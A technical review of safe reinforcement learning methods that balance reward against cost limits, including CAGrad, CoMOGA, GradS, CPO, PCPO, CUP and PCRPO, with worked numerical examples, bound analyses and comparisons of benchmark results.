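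The main objective can weight its component objectives unequally. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied CAGrad to language models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a user-chosen weight for each objective. They argue that the correction can overshoot toward an objective the user gave little weight, especially when gradients are noisy. They therefore cap each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user chose. In tests on summarisation and safety with three model families, this gave better trade-offs than existing methods. But if the user gives safety a low weight, the cap limits the correction that would protect it.

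### Rankings on ten robot tasks

On the ten Meta-World tasks, Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 83% for CAGrad and 72% for PCGrad. On the 50-task version, the rates were 52% and 50%. A variant of CAGrad that computes separate gradients for only a few randomly chosen tasks per step reached 82% on the ten tasks and 50% on the 50 tasks, and ran two to five times as fast as PCGrad.

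*Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (Hassanpour, Janjua and colleagues, 2025) replaces CAGrad's ball with a cone. Its method, ConicGrad, limits the angle between the update and g_0 and sets the update's length separately. In the worked example, the update must turn at least 26.6 degrees away from (1, 2) before the old cost stops rising. CAGrad with c = 0.5 can turn it by up to 30 degrees. In ConicGrad, c is the smallest allowed cosine of the angle, so a value of 0.5 permits 60 degrees. The algorithm fixes the multiplier on this constraint at 1 instead of solving for it, so the cone is not a strict bound.

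Hassanpour and colleagues compared success rates on the ten tasks. Their comparison included SDMGrad, another method that keeps the update near the average gradient; FAMO, which is related to MGDA but needs less computation; and NashMTL, which chooses the update by solving a bargaining game between tasks.

| Method | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A separate agent for each task | 0.90 | 0.03 |
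| ConicGrad | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| SDMGrad | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| CAGrad | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| FAMO | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| NashMTL, as rerun by FAMO's developers | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| PCGrad | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Plain joint training | 0.49 | 0.07 |

ConicGrad beats PCGrad by far more than the uncertainty, but it beats CAGrad by only about one standard error. The original NashMTL result was 0.91, which would have put that method first.

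The figures for CAGrad, PCGrad and joint training match those in Liu and colleagues' table from four years earlier, so the comparison combines results from separate sets of runs. Differences in set-up can affect the scores. *Meta-World+* (2025) retested several multi-task methods under two versions of the benchmark's reward functions, and every method scored higher on the ten tasks with the newer version. PCGrad was among the top two there, ahead of more recent designs. The 0.49 for joint training is also open to the objection that Kurin and colleagues raised against PCGrad's weak baseline. Like the earlier Meta-World experiments, these tests include no safety costs.

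### The cost of following a conflict-avoiding direction

All these methods compute their update from estimated gradients. In *Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) worked out how many samples it takes to keep the estimated update direction close to MGDA's, which they treat as the ideal. They call the distance between the two directions the "CA distance".

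In the worked example, the ideal direction is (−0.5, 0.5), with a weight of 1/8 on the reward and 7/8 on the cost. Each step in this direction raises the reward by 0.05 and lowers the cost by 0.05. The weights are hard to find. Wang and colleagues' algorithm adjusts them repeatedly using noisy gradient estimates, and the bound on their error falls only with the fourth root of the number of adjustments. Halving this bound therefore takes 16 times as many samples per policy update. Coming twice as close to a Pareto-stationary point also takes twice as many updates, so the total number of samples grows 32-fold. In general, an accuracy of ε requires on the order of ε⁻⁵ samples per task.

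A second version of the algorithm adjusts the weights only once per policy update. It needs on the order of ε⁻³ samples, so halving ε requires eight times as many, but the guaranteed CA distance no longer shrinks. Both figures are upper bounds for these algorithms, so a better method might need fewer samples. Both also exclude a further error from the critic, which Wang and colleagues assume is linear.

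The analysis assumes fresh samples from every task under the current policy, but a retained cost has no such samples. A faulty gradient can give CAGrad a bad update, as it did with projection. With the earlier faulty estimate of g_cost, (0.8, −0.6) instead of (1, 0), and c = 0.5, CAGrad computes the update (0.08, 3.06). According to the estimate, this step lowers the old cost by 0.18, but the true cost rises by 0.008.

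On the ten Meta-World tasks, the slower version reached a success rate of 81% and the faster one 76%, with standard errors of 9 and 11 points. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of weight adjustments per policy update. Going from none to ten raised the average from 75% to 81% and the worst task from 30% to 50%, but one task that had succeeded every time dropped to 80%.

### CoMOGA: limits in the same problem

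*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat safety as another objective from those that impose it as an explicit constraint. CoMOGA, from Kim, Hong and colleagues' *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is in the second group. It is designed for agents with several rewards and several costs, and it uses the slack directly.

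Its central idea is to turn each objective into a constraint as well. Instead of asking for the largest gain from a step of length ε, CoMOGA asks for the shortest step Δ that achieves a required gain:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to

⟨g_i, Δ⟩ ≥ ω_i ε ‖g_i‖ for every reward i,

J_k(θ) + ⟨b_k, Δ⟩ ≤ d_k for every cost k.

Here g_i is the gradient of reward i, and J_k, b_k and d_k are the current value, gradient and limit of cost k. The quantity ε ‖g_i‖ is what reward i would gain if the whole step served it alone, and the preference ω_i, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gain to demand. No reward may fall, so the update conflicts with none of them. If the solution is longer than ε, CoMOGA shortens it to ε. (Kim and colleagues also allow a different measure of length, based on how strongly each weight affects the policy's actions.)

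In the worked example, let ε = 0.5, the length of one plain step, and ω = 1. While the slack is large, the shortest step that gains 2.5 in reward is the plain step, so the first three steps raise the old cost from 24 to 24.9. Only 0.1 of slack remains for the fourth step, so the solution is (0.1, 0.55), which CoMOGA shortens to (0.089, 0.492). This step raises the reward by 2.24, and the cost reaches 24.99. The total reward gain after four steps is 9.7. Plain training gains 10.0 but breaks the limit, and the one-sided projection gains 6.4 because it never uses the slack.

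If the policy already violates a limit, CoMOGA drops the rewards from the problem and takes a recovery step, the shortest step that satisfies the remaining cost constraints. From a cost of 26, two steps of (−0.5, 0) would bring the cost back to 25, and each would lose 1.5 in reward. Recovery is necessary because curvature can carry a step over the limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that existing constrained methods of this kind may still violate their limits during learning.

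Kim and colleagues prove that a modified CoMOGA converges to a policy that meets every limit and that no other policy within those limits dominates. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, with a separate weight for each state-action pair, but not neural networks. The full algorithm adds a further approximation by computing an improved policy for each of many preferences and then training a single network to imitate them all, with no cost constraint in the imitation step.

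CoMOGA was tested on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots that had to match a commanded speed and save energy while keeping three costs within limits. These costs covered balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. It was also tested on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, where wheeled or sliding robots had to reach goals without entering hazard zones. Most competing methods handled limits with the Lagrangian method, which raises a cost's penalty weight while the cost is above its limit and lowers the weight otherwise.

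CoMOGA's final costs, averaged over five runs, stayed within every limit on all six tasks. Two of the three competing methods broke a limit on at least one navigation task. Kim and colleagues plot costs as curves against their limits and do not give single numbers for them. CoMOGA also had the largest hypervolume on every task. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible reward trade-offs a set of policies covers.

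Kim and colleagues tested whether CAGrad would have been enough by combining it with the Lagrangian method on the legged robots. The four-legged robot exceeded its body-height limit. The two-legged robot met all its limits, but its hypervolume was much smaller than with CoMOGA.

In principle, CoMOGA can treat a retained cost as one more constraint. Kim and colleagues estimate each cost and its gradient by averaging a critic's predictions over stored states, so for an old task, the quality of the states stored from it would limit the accuracy of both the slack and the gradient. CoMOGA also has little freedom when rewards conflict strongly, because its updates must not reduce any of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore find only a narrow part of the range of good trade-offs.

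### GradS: conflict between limits

Costs can conflict with one another as well as with rewards. Hao and colleagues sort the methods by the type of conflict they address: CoMOGA deals with conflict among objectives, GradS among safety constraints, and PCRPO between reward and safety. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GradS, gives the example of a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. Steering back into the lane may also prevent a collision, but slowing down to do so may take the car below the minimum speed.

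GradS compares cost gradients by their cosine similarity. Two constraints are redundant if the cosine is above a threshold κ and conflicting if it is below −σ. At each training step the algorithm

1. puts the constraints in random order and keeps the first;
2. goes through the rest, keeping each one only if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any already kept;
3. picks one of the kept constraints at random and uses only its gradient, multiplied by its current Lagrangian penalty weight and by the share of constraints kept.

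The two old costs from the A-GEM example have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. If σ is 0.5, GradS keeps whichever comes first and halves its gradient. Over many steps, each cost gets a quarter of the weight it would have if the agent added both penalties. The penalty weights, which keep rising while a cost is over its limit, have to compensate for this.

Yao and colleagues argue that redundant costs make the agent too cautious and conflicting ones keep it near its starting policy, so the random choice helps it explore. They do not claim that conflicting constraints rule out a good solution. Their convergence bound for the cost gradients includes a term proportional to the average number of constraints removed. This term does not shrink with longer training, so GradS may settle only near a stationary point.

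In the main tests, simulated balls, cars and drones earned reward for following a circle. One version of each task limited boundary crossings and high speed, which are often redundant. A harder version added a cost for low speed, which conflicts with the one for high speed. Yao and colleagues ran four Lagrangian algorithms on each, with five runs per algorithm, and report the worst cost as a multiple of its limit. The averages over the four algorithms were:

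| Task | GradS reward | GradS worst cost | Reward with all penalties added | Worst cost with all penalties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two costs | 250 | 1.10 | 238 | 1.03 |
| Drone, two costs | 367 | 0.92 | 230 | 0.84 |
| Ball, three costs | 293 | 0.77 | 164 | 1.68 |
| Car, three costs | 197 | 0.72 | 22 | 2.94 |

GradS earned more reward whether the costs conflicted or were only redundant. It was safer with conflicting costs but had slightly higher costs with redundant ones. Picking one constraint at random without the filter earned still more reward on the ball and car tasks, but its average worst costs were between 1.4 and 2.9 times the limit.

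With GradS, costs still exceeded the limit on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On the ball task with two costs, all four algorithms ended 3% to 20% above the limit. On the car task with three costs, one of the four averaged 1.18 times the limit, and the spread between runs was as large as that average. GradS doesn't check whether an update would break a limit, so a retained cost that conflicts with a current one would go unprotected whenever the filter dropped it or random selection skipped it.

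## Constrained update projection: returning the policy to the safe set

Gradient surgery changes an update whenever two gradients conflict, even if the old safety cost is far below its limit. Projection methods instead return the policy to the safe set, which contains every policy whose expected cost is at most the limit d. They predict the updated policy's expected cost and correct the update only if the prediction exceeds d. The angle between the gradients affects this prediction, but a conflict alone does not trigger a correction.

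In the worked example, one plain step is (0.3, 0.4) and raises the old cost by 0.3. The table compares the two kinds of projection at different starting costs, with a limit of 25. The last row reverses g_cost to (−1, 0), so the gradients no longer conflict.

| Old cost | Plain step's effect on it | Cost after gradient projection | Cost after projection onto the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.3 | 5 | 5.3 |
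| 24.9 | +0.3 | 24.9 | 25 |
| 26 | +0.3 | 26 | 25 |
| 26 | −0.3 | 25.7 | 25 |

In the last row, the gradients do not conflict, so gradient surgery does not change the step, even though the policy is still unsafe afterwards. Projection onto the safe set extends the step until the predicted cost reaches the limit.

### Constrained policy optimization

The modern versions descend from CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced for neural networks in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). They objected that an earlier gradient-projection method acted only on constraints that were already active, so it could not stop a policy from becoming unsafe.

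Checking a new policy's cost directly would mean running it. CPO instead predicts the cost from the current policy's experience. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra cost that follows from action a in state s, compared with the policy's average choice there. For a current policy π_k, the predicted cost of a new policy π is

J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the states s come from π_k, the actions a come from π, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. The prediction is correct to first order. It becomes less accurate as π moves away from π_k, because π then visits different states.

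CPO therefore also limits the size of each policy change. It maximises the predicted reward, subject to a predicted cost of at most d and an average KL divergence from π_k of at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and the policies within δ form the "trust region". Achiam and colleagues prove that after such an update

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²,

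where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state.

This bound is loose at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each time step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. As a practical safeguard, Achiam and colleagues constrain a larger cost, which adds the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the original cost.

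For large networks, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. In the worked example, with steps of length at most 0.5, CPO behaves much like CoMOGA, except that its fourth step, (0.1, 0.49), brings the cost to exactly 25. Starting from a cost of 26, where no allowed step reaches the limit, CPO takes the same two recovery steps as CoMOGA and loses 3.0 in reward.

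The experiments also address whether a well-chosen fixed penalty could replace projection. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1 it incurred very large costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn reward. A Lagrangian method kept the cost near its limit until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350. The cost then rose faster than the method could adjust the penalty weight. CPO, which computes new weights at every update, held the cost close to the limit. The necessary weight can therefore change abruptly when an agent acquires a new skill, as often happens when it learns a new task.

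### PCPO: improve first, then project

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split CPO's update into two steps. Their method, PCPO, first takes the best trust-region step for reward, ignoring the cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. If distance means ordinary distance between weights, the second step subtracts

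max(0, (⟨g_cost, Δ⟩ + J_c(π_k) − d) / ‖g_cost‖²) g_cost

from the reward step Δ. The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit, so the correction is zero whenever the prediction is safe.

In the worked example, PCPO starts at a cost of 26 and takes the step (−1, 0.4), which brings the cost to the limit but loses 1.4 in reward. Its next step gains 1.6, for a net gain of 0.2 after two steps, while CPO has lost 3.0. But PCPO's first step is 1.08 long, more than twice what the trust region allows, so its cost prediction is less reliable. Accordingly, the bound that Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues give for a policy that starts over the limit grows with the size of the violation.

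PCPO can also project in policy space, measuring distance by KL divergence. Suppose a move (x, y) in the weights changes the policy by a KL divergence of ½(4x² + y²), the cost gradient is (1, 1), and the predicted excess is 0.2. Projection in weight space subtracts (0.1, 0.1), which changes the policy by 0.025. Projection by KL divergence subtracts (0.04, 0.16), which removes the same excess but changes the policy by only 0.016, because most of the correction falls on the weight that affects the agent's behaviour less.

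In experiments, the KL version improved reward more steadily, while the weight-space version kept the cost within its limit more reliably. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that the KL version can move the policy in a poor direction when the matrix describing how weights affect the policy is badly estimated, which may happen in large networks.

They also analyse where PCPO stops, assuming smooth functions and a convex safe set. It can stop below the cost limit only where the reward gradient is zero. PCGrad, by contrast, can stop at any cost level where the reward and cost gradients point in the same direction.

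The tests covered circle-running and fruit-gathering with a point robot and an ant, plus two traffic-control tasks. Averaged over the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. For the same reward improvement, PCPO accumulated 66 times fewer violations than CPO when the point robot ran circles and 15 times fewer when it gathered fruit.

### How CUP works

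CPO and PCPO both approximately solve equations involving a matrix with one row and one column per weight. *CAPSULE* (2026) points out that PCPO does this demanding computation in both of its steps. CUP (constrained update projection) keeps PCPO's two steps but performs them by ordinary gradient descent. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) also wanted to avoid the errors from treating reward and cost as linear in the weights.

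They build CUP's predictions on generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, a standard way of estimating advantages from experience. A critic V_c predicts the future cost from each state. The one-step error in its predictions is

e_t = c_t + γ V_c(s_{t+1}) − V_c(s_t),

where c_t is the observed cost. GAE adds up the present and later errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = e_t + γλ e_{t+1} + (γλ)² e_{t+2} + …

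As λ increases from 0 to 1, the estimate relies less on the critic, and so is less affected by its mistakes, but relies more on the observed costs, which are noisier. Researchers had long used GAE, including with CPO-style methods, but the CPO bound did not cover it.

Yang, Ji and colleagues derive a bound that does. Let γ̃ = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ), and let |S| be the number of possible states. For any new policy π,

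J_c(π) − J_c(π_k) ≤ E[A_c^GAE + 2ι ε_c D] / (1 − γ̃),

ι = γ̃ (γλ(|S| − 1) + 1) / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γλ)).

Here D is the share of probability that π moves between actions in a given state, and ε_c now bounds the critic's one-step errors under the new policy. A matching lower bound holds for reward. When λ = 0, the expression reduces to CPO's.

These bounds motivate the two steps of each update:

1. **Improvement.** Find the policy π_{k+½} that maximises the predicted reward advantage minus α_k √KL(π_k, π). The second term discourages large changes.
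2. **Projection.** Find the policy π_{k+1} nearest to π_{k+½} that satisfies J_c(π_k) + E[A_c^GAE] / (1 − γ̃) + β_k √KL(π_k, π) ≤ d. The last term on the left is a safety margin that grows with the policy change.

If π_k is within the limit, their main theorem gives

J_r(π_{k+1}) − J_r(π_k) ≥ −ι α_k √(2χ_k) ε_r / (1 − γ̃),

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + ι β_k √(2χ_k) ε_c / (1 − γ̃),

where χ_k is the average KL divergence between π_k and π_{k+½}, and ε_r is the counterpart of ε_c for reward.

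The bound guarantees nothing for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, because ι grows with the number of states and makes the bound infinite. With the experiments' values of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the coefficient on policy change is smaller than CPO's only if there are 21 states or fewer.

The factor β_k is also doubtful, because the bound from which the proof starts does not contain it. Setting β_k to zero removes the safety margin from the projection, yet the theorem then implies that the limit holds exactly. Without the factor, the possible violation would not vanish as β_k shrinks, contrary to the "asymptotic safety guarantee" that Yang, Ji and colleagues infer.

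### What the code does

The practical algorithm simplifies both steps. The improvement step uses PPO's objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage. The projection step minimises, by gradient descent on the same batch of experience,

KL(π_{k+½}, π) + ν × (predicted change in cost),

with no β_k margin. The multiplier ν sets how strongly the cost counts, and after each batch it changes to

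ν ← max(0, ν + η (J_c(π_k) − d)),

where η is now the multiplier's learning rate. An exact projection would use whatever ν brings the predicted cost down to d. CUP instead adjusts ν gradually, using the measured cost of the current policy. Yang, Ji and colleagues justify leaving out the predicted change by arguing that it is close to zero when the two policies are similar.

In practice CUP can therefore react late, like other Lagrangian methods. In the worked example, we can treat KL divergence as half the squared distance between weights and set η to 0.01, as in the experiments. The fourth step takes the cost to 25.2 because ν is still zero. Holding the cost steady requires ν = 0.3, but the first update raises ν by only 0.002. The cost keeps climbing for about 15 more steps and peaks near 28, whereas PCPO would have stopped it at 25.

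*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses this delay with a first-order method that adds a second correction whenever the cost exceeds its limit. The correction is proportional to the excess divided by ‖g_cost‖², the same ratio as in PCPO. In the worked example, applying the full correction would keep the excess at or below 0.3 while the multiplier catches up. *CSPO* also notes evidence that first-order methods can match or beat trust-region methods on robot-control benchmarks, so CUP's move to gradient descent need not reduce performance.

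### Benchmark results from 2022

Yang, Ji and colleagues compared CUP with the leading methods of the time on five simulated robot tasks. Four tasks limited a robot's speed, and the fifth required a humanoid to circle within a safe region. The baselines included CPO, PCPO, two Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS, which computes an ideal policy and then fits the network to it. The table gives average reward and cost over ten runs.

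| Task (cost limit) | CPO reward / cost | PCPO reward / cost | FOCOPS reward / cost | CUP reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,030 / 120.8 | 91 / 174.8 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper (83) | 876 / 76.6 | 215 / 36.6 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 18.8 / 42.1 | 37.7 / 74.4 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 33.4 / 23.3 |
| Humanoid (20) | 327 / 26.1 | 962 / 48.7 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
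| Humanoid circle (50) | 238 / 43.6 | 525 / 50.8 | 713 / 47.7 | 769 / 48.2 |

CUP was the only method whose average cost was within the limit on all five tasks. It also earned the most reward on every task except Swimmer, where the methods that earned more had costs at least twice the limit. On the humanoid circle task, its lead over FOCOPS was smaller than the spread across its own runs.

CUP did less well on four navigation tasks from Safety Gym, where the cost limit was 25. Its costs were 24.7, 26.7, 30.8 and 29.4, over the limit on three of the tasks. FOCOPS kept its costs below 20 on the two tasks that involved pressing buttons, but earned rewards of 8.4 and 9.5, compared with CUP's 19.5 and 12.1. Some of CUP's reward advantage on those two tasks may come from its higher costs.

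The ranking of methods also depends on who runs the test. PCPO kept to its limits well in its own paper but broke four of the five limits above. In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), CUP failed to keep two robots safe. Implementation and tuning evidently matter as much as the form of the projection.

### Analysis: what a retained cost would require

CPO, PCPO and CUP estimate costs from experience that the current policy has just collected. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), an extension of CPO, uses predictions of the same kind. As published, these methods constrain only costs that the agent is still measuring. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid a mug and then trains in a kitchen without one. The measured cost is zero, so ν falls to zero or stays there, and CUP trains for reward alone. Limiting the policy change does not solve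 the problem, because the limit applies to the average change over new-task states, and the policy may change much more in the states where the mug matters.

None of these papers tests an extension to retained costs, so its requirements have to be inferred from the equations. The first requirement is experience from the old task. With a simulator of that task, CUP's cost estimates would work unchanged. Without one, researchers could use Achiam and colleagues' bound, which holds for any two policies. They would replace π_k with the final policy from the old task, whose stored states and cost advantages would be enough to bound the current policy's cost without collecting new experience.

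The bound's error grows as the policy moves away from that starting point. Suppose the new policy shifts a share D of its action probability in every old-task state, and no cost advantage is larger than 1. At γ = 0.99, the error term can then reach 39,600 D². A slack of 1 therefore limits D to about 0.5%, even if the predicted cost does not rise. Wołczyk and colleagues also penalized departures from the old policy on stored states, but their penalty did not have to keep the policy within such a strict limit.

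Direct testing is an alternative to a worst-case bound. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) start from a safe controller and check each proposed update on a chosen set of safety-critical scenarios. Their constraint includes a term for curvature, and if an update fails the check, the algorithm assumes more curvature and tries again. In the earlier example where the old cost also includes half the square of the second weight and no slack is left, gradient projection raised the cost by 0.08 and gained 1.6 in reward. With a curvature constant of 1, Cao and colleagues' constraint gives the step (−0.04, 0.29), which gains 1.04 in reward without raising the cost. Scenarios from an old task could serve as the test set if researchers can still run them. The guarantee would cover only those scenarios. The published experiments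 are also small, covering a regression problem and a simple control system.

An extension would also need a separate constraint for each retained cost, with its own samples and critic, because an average can hide harm to one task. CUP's derivation covers only one cost. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest handling several by projecting onto each safe set in turn, but a later projection can undo an earlier one, as with PCGrad. When both old costs in the A-GEM example are at their limits, each further round of projections halves the step, shrinking it toward zero. Like GEM, CPO's formulation avoids repeated rounds by solving for all the constraints together, but CPO's published recovery step handles only one violated cost.

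Finally, at least one policy must satisfy all the limits at once. Success on each old task shows that its limit can be met, but not that one network can meet every limit together. A robot that never moves may satisfy many cost limits, so a common safe set can exist and still contain no useful policy. If one task also requires a minimum speed, even standing still violates a limit. Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limit by a margin. Yang, Ji and colleagues need a similar condition to replace the projection with a multiplier, but their proof relies on the current policy to satisfy it, so it fails for an agent that begins a new task exactly at its old limit.

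## Reward and cost gradients within a single safe-control task

CPO, PCPO and CUP correct an update when its predicted cost is too high, regardless of the angle between the reward and cost gradients. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced PCRPO (projection constraint-rectified policy optimization), which uses both the angle and the cost limit. It removes conflict between the two gradients, but only while the cost is close to its limit. Below, g_r and g_cost are the gradients of the reward and cost for the task the agent is currently training on. In the worked example, g_r = (3, 4) and g_cost = (1, 0).

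### CRPO and its oscillation near the limit

PCRPO modifies CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan published in 2021. CRPO follows g_r while the cost is within its limit and −g_cost when the cost exceeds it. Unlike a Lagrangian method, CRPO has no penalty weight to tune, and it does not have to start from a safe policy.

Near the limit, reward steps and cost steps partly undo each other. In the worked example, four reward steps raise the cost from 24 to 25.2, and two cost steps then bring it back to 25. From there, CRPO repeats a four-step cycle. One reward step gains 2.5 in reward and raises the cost to 25.3, and three cost steps return it to 25, each losing 0.3 in reward. One-sided projection gains as much reward in a single step as CRPO does in the whole cycle, 1.6, without going over the limit.

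Only a quarter of the steps in this cycle optimize the reward. The share can be similarly low in real training. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports 35.6% for CRPO.

### The three regimes of PCRPO

PCRPO replaces the single switching point with a band around the limit d. An upper bound h⁺ (zero or positive) and a lower bound h⁻ (zero or negative) set the band's width. PCRPO's developers call these numbers slack values, but they are settings, not the distance between the current cost and the limit. The update depends on where the cost J_c lies:

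- Above d + h⁺, the agent steps along −g_cost and ignores the reward.
- Below d + h⁻, it steps along g_r and ignores the cost.
- Inside the band, it combines the two directions.

If the gradients conflict, the combined update is

½ [g_r − (⟨g_r, g_cost⟩ / ‖g_cost‖²) g_cost] + ½ [−g_cost + (⟨g_r, g_cost⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r],

and otherwise it is the plain average ½ (g_r − g_cost). The practical algorithm also caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

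Suppose the bounds in the worked example are 0.5 and −0.5. Two reward steps raise the cost from 24 to 24.6, which is inside the band. Each combined step then raises the reward by 0.8 and lowers the cost by 0.032. When the cost falls below 24.5, a single reward step raises it by 0.3 and the pattern repeats. The cost stays between about 24.5 and 24.8, and the reward grows by about 0.96 per step, compared with 0.4 for CRPO. The policy still alternates between two kinds of update, but the cost stays within the limit and neither kind reduces the reward.

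When the reward and cost gradients conflict steadily, h⁻ largely determines the cost at which the policy settles. The upper bound matters only if noise, curvature or an unsafe starting policy puts the cost above the band.

Infinite bounds remove one of the regimes. With h⁺ = ∞ and h⁻ = 0, the agent never takes a cost-only step, and with h⁺ = 0 and h⁻ = −∞ it never takes a reward-only step. (*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* swaps these two cases in its prose, but its pseudocode follows the general rule.)

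### Comparisons and ablations

The PCRPO paper introduced a benchmark called Safety-MuJoCo, in which costs cover control effort and the robot's physical state as well as speed. It compared PCRPO with CRPO on two of the benchmark's tasks. In one, a two-legged walker was rewarded for moving forward, with a cost for effort. In the other, a humanoid was rewarded for standing up, with costs for effort and contact forces. PCRPO did better than CRPO on both reward and cost in both tasks. On the walker task, training ignored the cost for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so the comparison tests how well each method regains safety as well as how well it maintains it.

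Experiments on OmniSafe, an established software platform for safe reinforcement learning, compared PCRPO with PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with an adjustable penalty weight). Hopper and ant robots incurred a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed threshold. PCRPO stayed within its cost limit on both robots, earning the most reward on the hopper and about as much as the other methods on the ant. PCPO stayed within the limit on the ant but earned less reward, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on both robots.

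The developers present these results as learning curves, without a table of final rewards and costs. They chose a different band for each task. The band ran from 16 to 25 on the hopper, where the limit was 25, and from 0.25 to 0.75 on the ant, where the limit was 0.5. PCRPO requires tuning these bounds instead of a penalty weight.

An ablation on the walker, with a cost limit of 40, tested four choices of bounds. All four balanced reward and cost better than CRPO. With fixed bounds of ±20, the cost settled at the edge of the band. When both bounds shrank gradually to zero, the cost converged to the limit and the reward remained good. A wide band may therefore help early in training, but it has to narrow for the final policy to use the full cost limit.

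Hao and colleagues later included PCRPO in their own tests, on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium with different robots. Their averages over five runs give a less favourable picture:

| Robot | PCRPO violation rate / return | CUP violation rate / return | PPO-Lagrangian violation rate / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 42.8% / 22.0 | 41.1% / 21.0 | 46.5% / 19.3 |
| Car | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.5% / −1.4 | 48.5% / 25.8 |
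| Four-legged | 16.8% / 8.8 | 2.1% / 17.5 | 3.3% / 21.9 |
| Racecar | 6.6% / 15.2 | 15.2% / 4.0 | 17.6% / 3.3 |

PCRPO clearly beat CUP with the car and the racecar, but with the four-legged robot it had far more violations than either baseline and about half their return or less. These rates count violations, so a policy can keep its average cost within a limit and still score badly.

### Is a longer update a better one?

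*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* justifies the projected update partly by its length. It argues that when the gradients conflict, the projected average handles the conflict better than the plain average because it is at least as long. It makes the same argument against projecting only the safe direction −g_cost and leaving g_r unchanged. The table compares all three updates, with a step size of 0.1, for the usual reward gradient and for (4, 3).

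| Reward gradient | Update | Length | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Plain average | 2.24 | +1.10 | +0.100 |
| (3, 4) | Both directions projected | 2.26 | +0.80 | −0.032 |
| (3, 4) | Only the safe direction projected | 2.53 | +1.25 | +0.118 |
| (4, 3) | Plain average | 2.12 | +1.05 | +0.150 |
| (4, 3) | Both directions projected | 1.75 | +0.45 | −0.018 |
| (4, 3) | Only the safe direction projected | 2.52 | +1.25 | +0.182 |

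The claim about length fails for (4, 3), where PCRPO's update is shorter than the plain average. The proof is invalid because projection increases the multipliers on both original directions, but this doesn't guarantee a longer sum. When two vectors point partly against each other, adding more of one can shorten their sum. The claim about the one-sided version fails in both cases.

An update's length is also a poor measure of its quality. For each reward gradient, the longest update in the table raises the cost most, and only PCRPO's update lowers it. If the two gradients were equally long and the cosine between g_r and g_cost were 0.6, the projected average would have the same direction as the plain average and be 1.6 times as long. Multiplying the step size by 1.6 would then have the same effect as projection. Projection differs from a change in step size only when it changes the update's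 direction, which it does when the gradients have unequal lengths.

Yu and colleagues' theorem about single PCGrad steps in fact requires the projected update to be shorter than the plain update. The worked example fell outside the theorem because the projected update's squared length was 1.024 times that of the plain update.

### Does PCGrad project only one gradient?

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes PCGrad, the published gradient-surgery algorithm, as the version that projects only the safe direction. The paper objects that the resulting update can still conflict with safety. The table supports that objection, but the description is wrong because PCGrad goes through every task in turn and so projects both gradients when two tasks conflict. Its update in the worked example is (−0.64, 4.48), exactly twice PCRPO's (−0.32, 2.24). The paper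 also criticizes PCGrad for ignoring gradients that do not conflict, but Yu and colleagues deliberately leave those gradients unchanged and add them, while PCRPO averages them.

Inside the band, PCRPO is therefore PCGrad with half the step size. Its own contribution is the rule for when to use that update.

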